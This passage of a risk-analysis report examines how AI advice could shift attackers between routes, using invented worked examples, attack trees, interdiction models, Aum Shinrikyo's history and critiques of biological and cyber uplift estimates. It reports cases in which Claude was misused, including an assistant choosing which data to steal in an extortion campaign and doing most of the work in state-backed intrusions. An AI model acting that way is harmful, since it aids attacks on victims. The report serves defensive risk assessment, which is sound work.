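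This work is also difficult to apply to AI because a lock only makes one route worse, while an adviser can make the next route easier to find. If offenders mostly give up because finding a replacement takes effort and knowledge, past displacement rates would underestimate how much switching an adviser could cause. If they give up because they were never very motivated, the rates may be a fair guide. The evaluations cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measured where crime went, not why offenders stopped.

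### Aum Shinrikyo

The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo comes close to showing one group changing its mind about methods, which counts of events cannot show. In 1995, its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the group's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of whom were awaiting execution.

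The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered work on biological weapons after his party failed badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. The first attacks harmed nobody. In 1992 the group started again with a different agent, and in 1993 it went back to the first, again without causing casualties. During these years it was also developing chemical weapons, which eventually killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the group pursued chemical weapons alongside the biological programme and ultimately as a substitute for it.

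Asahara's own explanation of the failures supports this reading, as does the order of events. According to Bleek, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts on weapons that would not work. In the choice model, his estimate q̂_r for the biological route had fallen sharply, while another route was already in his known-route set. According to Danzig and colleagues, the group had shown a similar readiness to change methods much earlier. When members planned the murder of a lawyer in 1989, they discussed a poison the group did not have, but eventually used other means. Danzig and colleagues also describe switching back and forth between biological, chemical and conventional weapons as a trait of the group's later attacks.

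However, the switch was slow and incomplete. Aum was already building chemical facilities in autumn 1990, before most of its biological failures, so the chemical programme did not begin as a response to them. The group also kept returning to a route that had failed. It went ahead with its first biological attacks although tests on mice had shown no toxic effect. Danzig and colleagues think that Aum's hierarchy concentrated power and money among people who were badly placed to judge the programmes, and that its secrecy cut it off from outside skills.

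An AI adviser could have given Aum a second opinion without the risk of recruiting an expert. But Aum's leaders ignored their own test results, so they might have ignored the adviser too. Aum's history supports both guesses, so it is weak evidence about the effect of advice.

The evidence on motives is also thin. The researchers could speak to prisoners for at most an hour at a time, without recording, and the head of the biological programme, who was best placed to explain why the group changed direction, would not talk to them. Bleek warns against generalising from one very unusual group. There is also a selection problem, since Aum attracted this much study partly because it eventually killed people. A group that failed with one weapon and then disbanded would be far less likely to have its decisions studied.

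### Attackers who used AI

Several attackers are known to have used AI systems in 2025. To show that AI changed an attacker's route, investigators need to know what the person planned before using it, what it suggested, and what the person did next. Police and AI companies have usually published only part of this information.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, set off an explosion in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. A few days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack, and they released some of his questions. OpenAI said its model had given him information that was already public. The published questions were about details of an attack whose general form he had apparently settled, which fits the idea that AI helped with a choice he had already made. They do not show how he made that choice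 or whether he had discussed it with a chatbot earlier.

The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, leaves a similar gap in the evidence. The bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the explosion. Federal prosecutors later charged a man with supplying him, citing records of Bartkus using an AI chat application to research explosives. Someone who asks about explosives has already chosen the broad method, though the answers could still have changed which version of it Bartkus used. A court case against a supplier is also not designed to establish why the bomber chose a bomb.

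In both cases, most of the evidence consists of questions that already name the method, much like the requests of chat users in Allu and Kagan's ticket study. Investigators who search a suspect's messages for incriminating terms will also tend to find the later, more specific conversations. A switch would be most likely to happen in an early, vague conversation about what someone wanted to achieve, which would also be the easiest to overlook.

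The companies' reports on cybercrime contain more about how the person and the AI divided the work. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. The criminal had given the assistant written instructions about preferred tactics, but Anthropic said the assistant still made some tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take.

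That is evidence of AI making choices inside an attack, and it may have increased the number of victims, which Murray and colleagues would call volume uplift. It is weaker evidence that AI changed the route as a whole. Extortionists often lock victims out of their systems, but this criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether the assistant proposed this, and the criminal could easily have thought of it, because others had already used the same threat.

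In the same report, Anthropic described another user, who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and seemed unable to write or repair its main components without Claude. If that assessment is right, AI let this person take a route they couldn't take before, and the route-share formula would count the entire effect as switching. But Anthropic could only observe what the user did with Claude. Without Claude, the user might have bought ransomware from someone else, committed a different crime or done nothing, and the estimated effect would differ in each case.

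In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions at about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but people had picked the targets and built the system that directed it. The operators had changed how they worked because a new tool was available, not because the AI advised them to. A company that looked only for harmful advice in its models' answers would miss this change, since the operators made the decision before sending the first message.

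Company reports can also miss cases of switching. Anthropic can see an account's activity on its own service, and it reports the misuse that it detects and chooses to publish. Someone who learned of an unfamiliar route by asking a general question and then pursued it elsewhere would leave only one harmless-looking conversation. Prosecutors with access to a suspect's devices could find better evidence by comparing the dates of conversations with those of purchases, notes and earlier searches. If the suspect had prepared for one method, discussed alternatives with a chatbot and then begun preparing for another, that would be fairly strong evidence of switching, though the suspect might have changed plans anyway.

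## What a fixed chain of stages gets wrong

Few recorded cases show whether AI changed an attacker's route, so nobody can yet say how often this happens. We can still work out what happens to a risk estimate when some attackers change route but the analyst assumes that none do, as in every fixed-chain model.

### Two routes worked through

Suppose a group of actors share an aim and know only route A. An AI adviser could also tell them about route B. Both routes are invented and have three stages, and the numbers for route A are new.

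| Route | Planning | Acquisition | Use | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without AI | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| A, with AI | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| B, with AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Without AI, every attacker takes route A, and one attempt in 200 (0.005) succeeds. Researchers run a trial on route A and find that AI raises the chance of passing the planning stage from 0.5 to 0.6 but doesn't change the chances of passing the other two. The fixed-chain estimate of success with AI is therefore 0.006, or 1.2 times the baseline. The researchers could reasonably report that AI makes little difference, since acquisition still stops 98% of the attackers who reach it.

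Now suppose the advice also moves half the actors to B. The chance of success becomes 0.5 × 0.006 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.013, which is 2.6 times the baseline. Under the two-term split of the route-share formula, easing adds 0.001 and switching adds 0.007. Seven eighths of the increase therefore comes from actors changing route, even though the researchers' trial was accurate.

Even a much larger effect on planning would not have revealed this. If AI made planning on A certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would reach only 0.01, twice the baseline. Moving 29% of the actors to B would also raise it to 0.01, with planning still at 0.6.

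Route B fails 49 times in 50, and its first and last stages are harder than A's. It works better overall because the chance of getting through acquisition is ten times as high. If B's overall chance of success were below 0.006, the fixed-chain estimate would be too high for people who switched to B, instead of too low. The researchers can't tell which is true from the trial on route A.

### When the other route does less harm

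A successful attack on route B might also do less damage than one on route A. If a success on A does 1 unit of harm, expected harm is 0.005 without AI and 0.006 in the fixed-chain estimate. If a success on B does a tenth as much harm and half the actors switch to B, expected harm is 0.5 × 0.006 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004. Attacks then succeed 2.6 times as often as they would without AI, but expected harm is a fifth lower, and the fixed-chain estimate is 50% too high.

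If h is B's harm as a fraction of A's, expected harm after the switch is 0.003 + 0.01h. This equals the baseline of 0.005 when h is 0.2 and the fixed-chain estimate when h is 0.3. Above 0.3, the fixed-chain estimate is too low. That threshold is the ratio of the two success rates, 0.006 / 0.02, so the number of people who switch affects the size of the error but not the threshold.

Attackers' motives make a fixed chain more likely to err in one direction than the other. An actor who cares only about doing harm, faces the same costs on both routes and judges both correctly would compare 0.006 with 0.02h and move to B only when h is above 0.3. Every such switch raises expected harm above the fixed-chain estimate. The estimate can be too high only if people switch or give up for other reasons, for example because they want any success at all, because B costs less, or because they are wrong about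 B. To tell which way a fixed chain errs, an analyst therefore needs to know what the attackers want as well as what the routes are like.

### Where the error enters

An analyst can make three separate mistakes in this example, and correcting one does not correct the others.

One mistake is to apply success rates measured on one route to another where nobody has measured them. Suppose the analyst learns that half the actors have moved to B but has data only from A, and so uses A's acquisition rate of 0.02 for both. B's chance of success then comes out at 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.002, and the overall chance at 0.004. The analyst would conclude that the advice had made attacks less likely to succeed, when it had made them 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

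Real models also use data from one task to estimate success at another, because nobody can run a trial on every route. Righetti bases his estimate of laboratory success on one reference virus, though he notes that viruses vary greatly in difficulty. Murray and colleagues found no suitable AI benchmark for some steps of a cyberattack, such as deceiving people, so they used scores on hacking tests and assumed these would give some indication.

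Another mistake is to treat ideation only as a stage that people pass or fail. Ideation also decides which later stages they will face. In the example, imagine 1,000 actors after AI becomes available, with 500 on each route. On A, 300 pass planning, 6 of those pass acquisition and 3 succeed. On B, the numbers are 200, 40 and 10. An analyst who counted people at each stage without knowing their routes would see this:

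| Stage | Before AI | After AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Acquisition | 0.02 | 0.092 | 4.6 |
| Use | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Whole route | 0.005 | 0.013 | 2.6 |

The overall figure is right, because the chain rule holds for any group of people. But the gain appears at the acquisition stage, even though the AI didn't teach anyone acquisition skills, while the planning stage, where the advice had its effect, seems unchanged. A study that tested only planning skill would miss the effect for the same reason.

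Murray and colleagues face a version of this problem in their cyber models. In some models, they assign the preparatory steps a 100% chance of success because an attack that fails at preparation never starts. They acknowledge that preparation can be good or bad, such as when an attacker's research leads to an industry that is easy to exploit, and account for this by raising the probabilities of the later steps. This gives the right total if the estimators remember to do it, but the model no longer includes the attacker's choice.

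The team's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), makes the simplification a rule. It advises against dividing an attack into steps whose different outcomes would lead to different attack paths, so that the model stays simple enough to estimate. Ideation is such a step, so an analyst who follows the rule has to leave out the attacker's choice of route.

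The remaining mistake is to assume that a stage with no measured uplift will keep holding attackers back. The trial on route A correctly found that AI did not help with acquisition, but acquisition on that route may not keep protecting people, because 10 of the 13 attackers who succeed in the example never had to attempt it.

This matters when defenders decide what to protect. Murray and colleagues suggest in the methodology paper that risk models can identify critical bottlenecks where safeguards should be concentrated. Suppose defenders halve the acquisition rate on A from 0.02 to 0.01. The fixed-chain estimate halves too, from 0.006 to 0.003. With half the actors on B, the true figure falls only from 0.013 to 0.0115, or about 12%. If the new protection pushed the remaining actors on A to B, success would rise to 0.02. Research on displacement suggests that some of them would give up instead,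 in which case success would fall by more than 12%.

### One scenario in depth

The most detailed published estimate of biological risk from AI follows a single scenario. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one;
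- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release starts an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years;
- the average number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

Righetti puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI help he considers, which corresponds to about 2,000 expected deaths a year. He then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make the reference virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. With this system, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual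 chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year.

Most of the increase comes from two changes. Righetti raises laboratory success elevenfold for the graduates, twofold for the biologists and roughly tenfold for everyone else. He also doubles the share of people who would try, except among the biologists, because he expects more people to attempt something they think they can do. He does not change the number of people, their success outside the laboratory, the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic or the 2.5 million deaths if it does.

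The scenario includes AI help with planning, yet success outside the laboratory doesn't change. Righetti reasons that two effects roughly cancel. The few people who could do the laboratory work without AI were unusually capable, so they would also have managed the practical side well. AI would bring in less capable people and then help them. This is plausible, but it means that the effect of better planning isn't visible in the numbers, and a change of plan would be even harder to find.

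The model does account for choice, through the share of people who would try. Righetti estimates this share partly by asking whether past attackers who used other means would have pursued an epidemic if they could, so it works like a route share for this one scenario. Multiplying his published central values gives an annual chance of 0.16% before and 1.1% after, close to the results of his simulation. If willingness to try had stayed the same, the second figure would be about 0.7%. So a little under half of the increase depends on an assumption about how many more people would take this route, and trials of laboratory skill can't test that assumption.

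When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success to about 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness to try, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000. He warns that such interactions are hard to measure and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate.

The model does not record where the new recruits come from. Some may be people who would otherwise have done nothing, and others people who would have attacked in a different way. For the second group, AI adds only the difference in harm between the two attacks. The model also does not follow people who leave. Righetti estimates that the number of people who persist roughly halves each time the effort doubles, and suggests that many stop because they could turn to other methods. His calculation treats those who stop as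 harmless from then on. If an adviser helped them find another method, any harm they did would need a separate estimate.

In a further scenario, AI also helps the attacker identify a more dangerous pathogen. Nobody becomes more able to make a virus, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes that the average epidemic would kill four times as many people. Advice about what to make can therefore add far more expected deaths by making epidemics deadlier than by making them more likely. To include this effect, Righetti had to set up a new scenario and choose new values for the later quantities by hand.

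Righetti writes that his estimate might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system with these abilities. It covers people with few resources acquiring skills that others already have, and leaves out better-funded groups and new capabilities. He also says that the same AI could add risk through chemical weapons and other routes. This holds if AI raises the risk from those other routes or leaves it unchanged, but it does not make the estimate a lower bound for his own scenario. If advice drew some of the 981,000 towards other methods, the 1.0% would be too high, and total risk could also be lower than he estimated if those methods did much less harm.

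The 90% range for the annual chance with AI is wide, from 0.15% to 12.75%, but it covers only uncertainty about the numbers within the scenario and assumes that the scenario itself is right. It therefore leaves out any error from ignoring switching, which could be a factor of two or three. The outside review has the same limit. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave a median increase from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's own estimate. They were all estimating the same kind of attack, so their agreement isn't evidence that attackers would stick to it.

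### Nine cyber scenarios

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, led the work on the cyber models. For each of nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. They build the chance of success from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 objectives that hackers pursue, such as getting into a network or taking data out. The attacker must achieve every objective they include, and estimators judge the chance of each one assuming that the attacker has achieved the previous one.

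Modeled expected damage is higher in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI systems of October 2025. It is higher again with a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in the two benchmarks the team used. In some scenarios the increase comes mostly from AI adding attackers, while in others it comes mostly from AI improving their chances of success or raising the damage they do.

The two decreases, in espionage by the most capable states and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues think they arise partly because the language models that supplied most of the estimates predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The models' ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline, which lowered some averages. Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and predicted a much larger increase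 than the language models did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The team advises against using the exact figures to make decisions.

Covering nine scenarios gives the team a better chance of noticing a change of route than covering one, but how much better depends on which nine it selects. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count about 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They consider it sensible to favor historically common ones, and they recommend adding a few novel scenarios, including attacks that used to be impossible. But favoring common combinations makes the team less likely to select routes that people rarely took because they did not know about them, which are the routes that new advice could make popular.

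The team's rule of dropping scenarios where AI adds little could also exclude route B. AI doesn't make any stage of route B easier, so the team would keep it only if the analyst foresaw that more people would choose it.

Two pairs of scenarios come close to testing for switching. Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, to see whether AI would draw attackers towards bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the number of attackers rose for small companies and hardly changed for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially with the more capable hypothetical AI, although successful attacks on large sites grew by less.

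These results can't show whether the same attackers moved, since each scenario has its own count of attackers. Adding up scenarios can therefore give the wrong total. In the worked example, 100 actors achieve 0.5 successes without AI. Once 50 have moved to B, they achieve 0.3 on A and 1.0 on B, a total of 1.3. An analyst who models each route separately and leaves the numbers of actors unchanged will get 0.6, because the model of B has no actors in it. Adding 50 actors to B without removing them from A gives 1.6. The analyst will get 1.3 only by keeping the total number of actors fixed and working out how they divide between the routes.

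Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They left out multiple attack paths to keep the models simple, which they say makes the estimators' task harder because a single number has to cover every way of achieving an objective. They also say that judging total cyber risk would take many more models. One scenario, about criminals who steal and sell login details, traces only one of the ways buyers could use them. They also describe a ransomware group that used to both lock victims' files and steal data, but now increasingly just steals data. A model of the group's old method would overstate one step and miss the new method, so they expect to keep revising and replacing their models.

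### Why analysts still fix the route

Righetti keeps to a single scenario because it allows more depth and rigour. For each quantity he could gather historical cases, comparable events and expert forecasts, and readers can replace any number they disagree with. He would have had much less to say about each of the 400 combinations in his table. He also chose his scenario because few others could kill as many people. If the neglected routes do very little harm, leaving them out has a large effect on the estimated number of attacks but a small effect on expected deaths.

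Adding detail has a drawback even when a model covers only one route. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that an expert who estimates a broad step, such as whether a state could get into a network, can allow for all the ways of doing it. An analyst who splits the step into specific techniques has to name particular pathways and inevitably leaves some out. Coarse models may therefore be less affected than fine ones when attackers switch routes, but with a coarse model nobody knows which routes each expert had in mind, or whether any of them thought about AI suggesting a new one.

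Mapping every alternative route would also take a lot of work. Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which are diagrams of the different series of steps that could lead to the same result. They decided against using them because data on particular networks are sparse and the experts might have had to supply an impossible number of estimates. The one scenario that human experts assessed had no branches, and it still required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. A model with many routes and almost no data on most of them could easily be less accurate than a good model of one route.

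The strength of this defence depends on what the estimate is for. Righetti concludes that his scenario with AI help would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a good reason to add safeguards even if he has missed other routes, unless AI would also lead most of these attackers to something much less harmful. A low estimate for one route is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. In the worked example, a developer who required extra safeguards only when risk doubled would release the system without them, because the fixed-chain estimate is that attacks become 1.2 times as likely to succeed, when they would become 2.6 times as likely.

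Checking the numbers more carefully would not help that developer. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a specialist will notice a wrong number, but the test did not cover whether a specialist would notice that a model has left out a route.

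## When the set of stages itself changes

A model that contained both route A and route B would avoid the errors in the worked example, but only because somebody had already identified both routes. It would still treat each route as a fixed list of stages, and AI might also change the list. Two stages could merge, a stage could disappear, or a stage could gain an alternative while the rest of the route stays the same.

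When a stage that attackers pass with probability p disappears, the chance of completing the route is multiplied by 1/p, the same gain that perfect help at that stage would give. When two stages with chances of 0.3 and 0.4 merge into one with a chance of 0.3, the chance of getting through that part of the route rises from 0.12 to 0.3, although nobody has become better at either of the old stages. An analyst who knew about such a change could include it in an ordinary chain of stages, but it is difficult to find out that the change has happened.

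### Attack trees

To represent such changes, a model has to show which steps depend on each other and which can replace each other. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed a diagram that does this for computer security. The attacker's goal is at the top, and branches lead down to smaller goals and finally to single steps. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. Picking the lock, cutting the safe open and learning the combination are alternatives, so they meet at an OR node, where any one branch is enough. Eavesdropping on the combination requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the numbers, so those two steps meet at an AND node, where the attacker needs every branch.

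The analyst gives each step a value and works up the tree. For costs, an AND node takes the sum of its branches and an OR node takes the cheapest one. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the person who knows the combination a better salary might raise the necessary bribe by $60,000, to $80,000. But the attacker would then use threats instead, at $60,000, so the cost of opening the safe would rise by only $40,000.

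A route in such a diagram is a set of steps that reaches the goal, with no unnecessary steps. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) calls this a minimal attack. In one of its examples, a thief can get a PIN code either by stealing a notebook or by a two-step cryptographic attack. These two minimal attacks have no steps in common.

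Other routes do share steps, which makes the calculation harder. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which works 10% of the time, and each then has its own step that works 50% of the time, so each route alone has a 5% chance. If an attacker can try both, an analyst who treats them as independent will get 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The right answer is 7.5%, because the attacker has a 10% chance of passing the shared step and then a 75% chance that at least one of the other two steps works. With ten such routes, assuming independence gives 40%, although the true chance cannot exceed the 10% chance of passing the shared step.

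*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) traces the error to working up the diagram one node at a time. The calculation at each node uses only what lies below it, so it can't account for a neighbouring branch that relies on the same step. The paper also proves that finding the smallest minimal attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues offer a general method that is often quick in practice.

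### The most promising route as the shortest path

A map can show the same information. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Phillips and Swiler represent an attack on a computer network as points joined by links. Each point is a state the attacker has reached, each link is an action, and any path from the start to the goal is a route.

Because the chance of completing a path is a product, an analyst can use logarithms to turn it into a sum. If each link has the length

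length = −ln p

then a certain step has length 0, an unlikely step is long, and the shortest path is the route with the highest chance of success. Standard route-finding algorithms can then search a large map quickly. Phillips and Swiler point out that this requires the chances of success at different links to be independent.

Suppose a route has three stages with chances of success of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.5. A new method gives attackers another way through the middle stage, with a 0.1 chance of success.

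| Stage | Chance | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Middle, old method | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Middle, new method | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The old path has a length of 5.30, which corresponds to a 0.005 chance of success, and the new path has a length of 3.69, which corresponds to 0.025. End-to-end success is therefore five times as likely, but a study of the old middle stage would still find a 2% pass rate with or without AI.

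The gain would be smaller if some attackers never learned of the new method. If half used it, the overall chance of success would be 0.015, three times the original. The gain would disappear if the new method produced something harder to use, so that the last stage worked 10% of the time instead of 50%. An analyst therefore has to check whether the later stages stay the same for attackers who use the new method.

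When the stages stay the same, a map needs far fewer estimates than a list of routes. For example, four stages with two methods each give 16 routes, which would take 64 estimates if listed separately but only eight on a map. A map can also reveal routes that nobody had listed, since any chain of links from start to goal counts. Phillips and Swiler expected their system to find new attacks by joining parts of known ones. However, they had not yet built a map of realistic size, and no search can find a path through a link that the analysts left out.

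### When a stage limits the whole threat

A stage limits the whole threat only if every route passes through it. An analyst can test this by deleting the stage from the map and looking for a path that still reaches the goal. If one exists, the stage is not a barrier to the threat as a whole, even if it stops 98% of the people who attempt it.

In the worked example, the old middle stage no longer passes this test now that the new method exists. The first and last stages still do. No route can succeed more often than a stage it has to go through, so the old middle stage used to keep success below 2%. Now the two middle methods have to be considered together, because every route uses one or the other. For attackers who try only one method, the easier method limits success to 10%.

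One workable route around a stage shows that it isn't a general barrier, but failing to find one may only mean that the map of routes is incomplete. Schneier advises analysts to have someone else add to their attack tree and to repeat this, perhaps over several months, though he admits that they may still forget an attack. Analysts who favour familiar scenarios, as the SaferAI team did in its cyber models, are especially likely to assume that a stage on every familiar route is on every possible route.

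An attacker can choose only among the routes they know about, so advice can remove a barrier for that attacker without changing what is technically possible.

### Defending against a planner who can re-plan

In network interdiction, a branch of operations research, a defender with a limited budget changes a network, and an attacker then takes the best remaining path. *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) studies a version in which the attacker wants to cross the network undetected. The defender places sensors on some links without knowing where the attacker will start or finish. Each sensor lowers the chance of crossing its link undetected. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's chance of evading detection on the best path, averaged over the possible start and end points.

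In the worked example, suppose the defender cuts the new middle method's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.02. Overall success falls from 0.025 to 0.005. Further work on the new method achieves nothing, because attackers can go back to the old one. Work on the first stage has no such limit, since both middle methods depend on it. Cutting the first stage's chance from 0.5 to 0.05 instead would reduce overall success from 0.025 to 0.0025.

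This reasoning assumes that attackers always find the best path. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) replaces that assumption with a probability for each path, much like the route shares in the choice model. The table applies the same idea to the worked example, assuming that attackers do not change method in response to the defence. Each figure is the number of successes in 100,000 attempts.

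| Defence | 10% use the new method | 50% use it | All use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Halve the chance on the old method | 475 | 1,375 | 2,500 |
| Halve the chance on the new method | 575 | 875 | 1,250 |
| Halve the chance at the shared first stage | 350 | 750 | 1,250 |

The old method is the better of the two to defend until more than a sixth of people use the new one. Halving the first stage is at least as good as defending either method in every column, although a defender would also have to consider what each measure costs. Defences can backfire when attackers choose imperfectly. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* includes a small network in which blocking the link that looks best under the shortest-path assumption lowers the evader's expected cost.

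*On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005), from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, applies interdiction to a large industrial project instead of a journey. A planner wants to finish the project quickly, and a defender can delay a few of its tasks. The defender moves first, and the planner sees the delays and re-plans as well as possible. The planner may be able to pay to speed up some tasks, or choose between technologies that involve different tasks. These options make the defender's problem much harder, because even evaluating a single set of delays can be a hard optimisation problem.

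*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models an imaginary country with three alternative technologies. Without interference, the project takes 260 weeks. If the defender delays the two best-chosen tasks and the planner doesn't notice, it takes 356 weeks. If the planner notices and re-plans, free to change technology and move money between tasks, it takes 348 weeks. Re-planning therefore recovers only 8 of the 96 weeks lost.

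The planner recovers so little because the three technologies share a weakness. Each includes its own version of one task, and every leading plan the algorithm found delayed all three versions. This supports defending steps that all routes share, but the finding depends on the list of three technologies. A fourth without that task could let the planner avoid the delay, and the algorithm could not find a technology that the analysts had not entered.

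The best task for a defender to delay can also be one that isn't currently holding the project up. Tasks can run side by side, so a project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks. In a small example, delaying any task on that chain makes the project two weeks late. Another task has two weeks to spare, but the defender can delay it by six, which makes the project four weeks late.

Brown and colleagues also removed one of the longest stages from the planner's list. The project still took 208 weeks, only a fifth less than before, because other preparation that had been running alongside that stage still had to be done. The time saved was therefore much less than the length of the stage.

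These results are about time, not the chance of success, and the defender's delays are assumptions. The planner also knows every option and responds perfectly. Later work relaxes or extends parts of this set-up. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) allows for uncertain task durations, and *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) adds a defender who can also act after an attack. In most of this work, however, the set of options stays fixed once the analyst has defined it.

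### What AI agents and specialised tools could change

AI agents plan tasks and carry them out using other software. The issue brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* considers what happens when agents operate specialised scientific software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, drew on discussions with experts for the brief and presents its concerns as preliminary. Several of the changes the brief describes would alter an attack graph, although it doesn't use one.

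Stages could merge. Someone using several specialised tools normally has to choose them, prepare the inputs, interpret the results and pass them from one tool to the next. If an agent did all of this, several stages that each required training could become a single stage of giving instructions. According to the brief, recent evaluations found that agents can already do initial tasks in choosing and operating such tools. These findings cover only some of the steps, and the brief gives no example of anyone completing a harmful project this way.

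Some developers restrict access to their tools, but the brief raises the possibility that an agent could approximate a restricted tool or find a different workflow. The restriction would then limit only the routes that need that tool. For this reason, the brief considers safeguards inside individual tools unlikely to be enough on their own. It recommends combining them with controls on agents and with later checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The protection from a later check depends on how many routes pass through it.

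A link may also exist only when an agent and a tool work together. An evaluator who tests them separately could find that neither provides the link, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating them in combination. This is a stronger requirement than testing whether a chatbot gives good advice, because an agent can change which steps a person needs to perform without teaching the person anything.

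The brief also describes agents helping with coordination and changes of plan, but says this might not alter the underlying scientific challenge. In that case, the help would be what this report calls easing, and the set of stages would stay the same.

### How to tell whether the structure has changed

A fluent description of an alternative would be weak evidence that one exists, since the plan might fail in practice. A test showing that an agent can operate a particular tool would be better evidence, but the output also has to be good enough for the next stage. The most direct evidence would be people completing a harmless stand-in task without a step that experts had thought necessary.

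Researchers could also look for people who fail the old stage when tested on it alone but still finish the project. These people cannot have learned the old skill, so they must have found a way around it. Their records would show which route they took, if the study let them choose their own methods.

Success rates can indirectly indicate that the set of stages has changed. If trials put the old stage at 2% and everyone has to pass it, no more than 2% of attempts can succeed from end to end. A rate of 12% on a suitable stand-in would mean people were getting around the stage, or the 2% figure was wrong for this group. But the worked example has an end-to-end rate of 2.5%, and researchers would need thousands of attempts to distinguish that from 2%, so a modest change in structure could easily go unnoticed.

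### Do hands-on stages remain on every route?

Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that AI changes much. Software can replace reading, planning and calculation, but someone still has to obtain physical things and handle them competently. If every route shares the same hands-on stage, the share of attackers who get through it caps the share who succeed, however many new links appear between the earlier stages.

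The strongest reason to expect structural change to have limited effects is that every route may share a hard stage, but this argument depends on how broadly the stage is defined. Hands-on work probably appears on every route to a physical attack, but it isn't equally hard on each. If it succeeds 2% of the time on one route and 20% on another, the shared label covers two different stages, and the limit on the whole threat is 20%. To show that physical work protects against all routes, a sceptic would need evidence that even the easiest version is hard for the people in question.

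Laboratory automation could also weaken the argument. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that laboratories that are more automated and open to outside users could further reduce the expertise that advanced research requires. But whoever ran such a laboratory could check customers and refuse requests, so attackers might only replace a stage that requires hands-on skill with one that requires a provider's approval.

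## Models that treat the route as the attacker's decision

A map of stages shows which routes exist, but not which one an attacker will take. To estimate that, an analyst can ask experts how likely each choice is, or can model how the attacker weighs the options and calculate the choice. American risk analysts argued over these two approaches for several years after 2006. Neither approach, as its supporters presented it, can represent what happens when an attacker gets better advice.

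### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. A presidential directive required a new one every two years to guide spending on defence. DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method, and the Council's committee reported in 2008.

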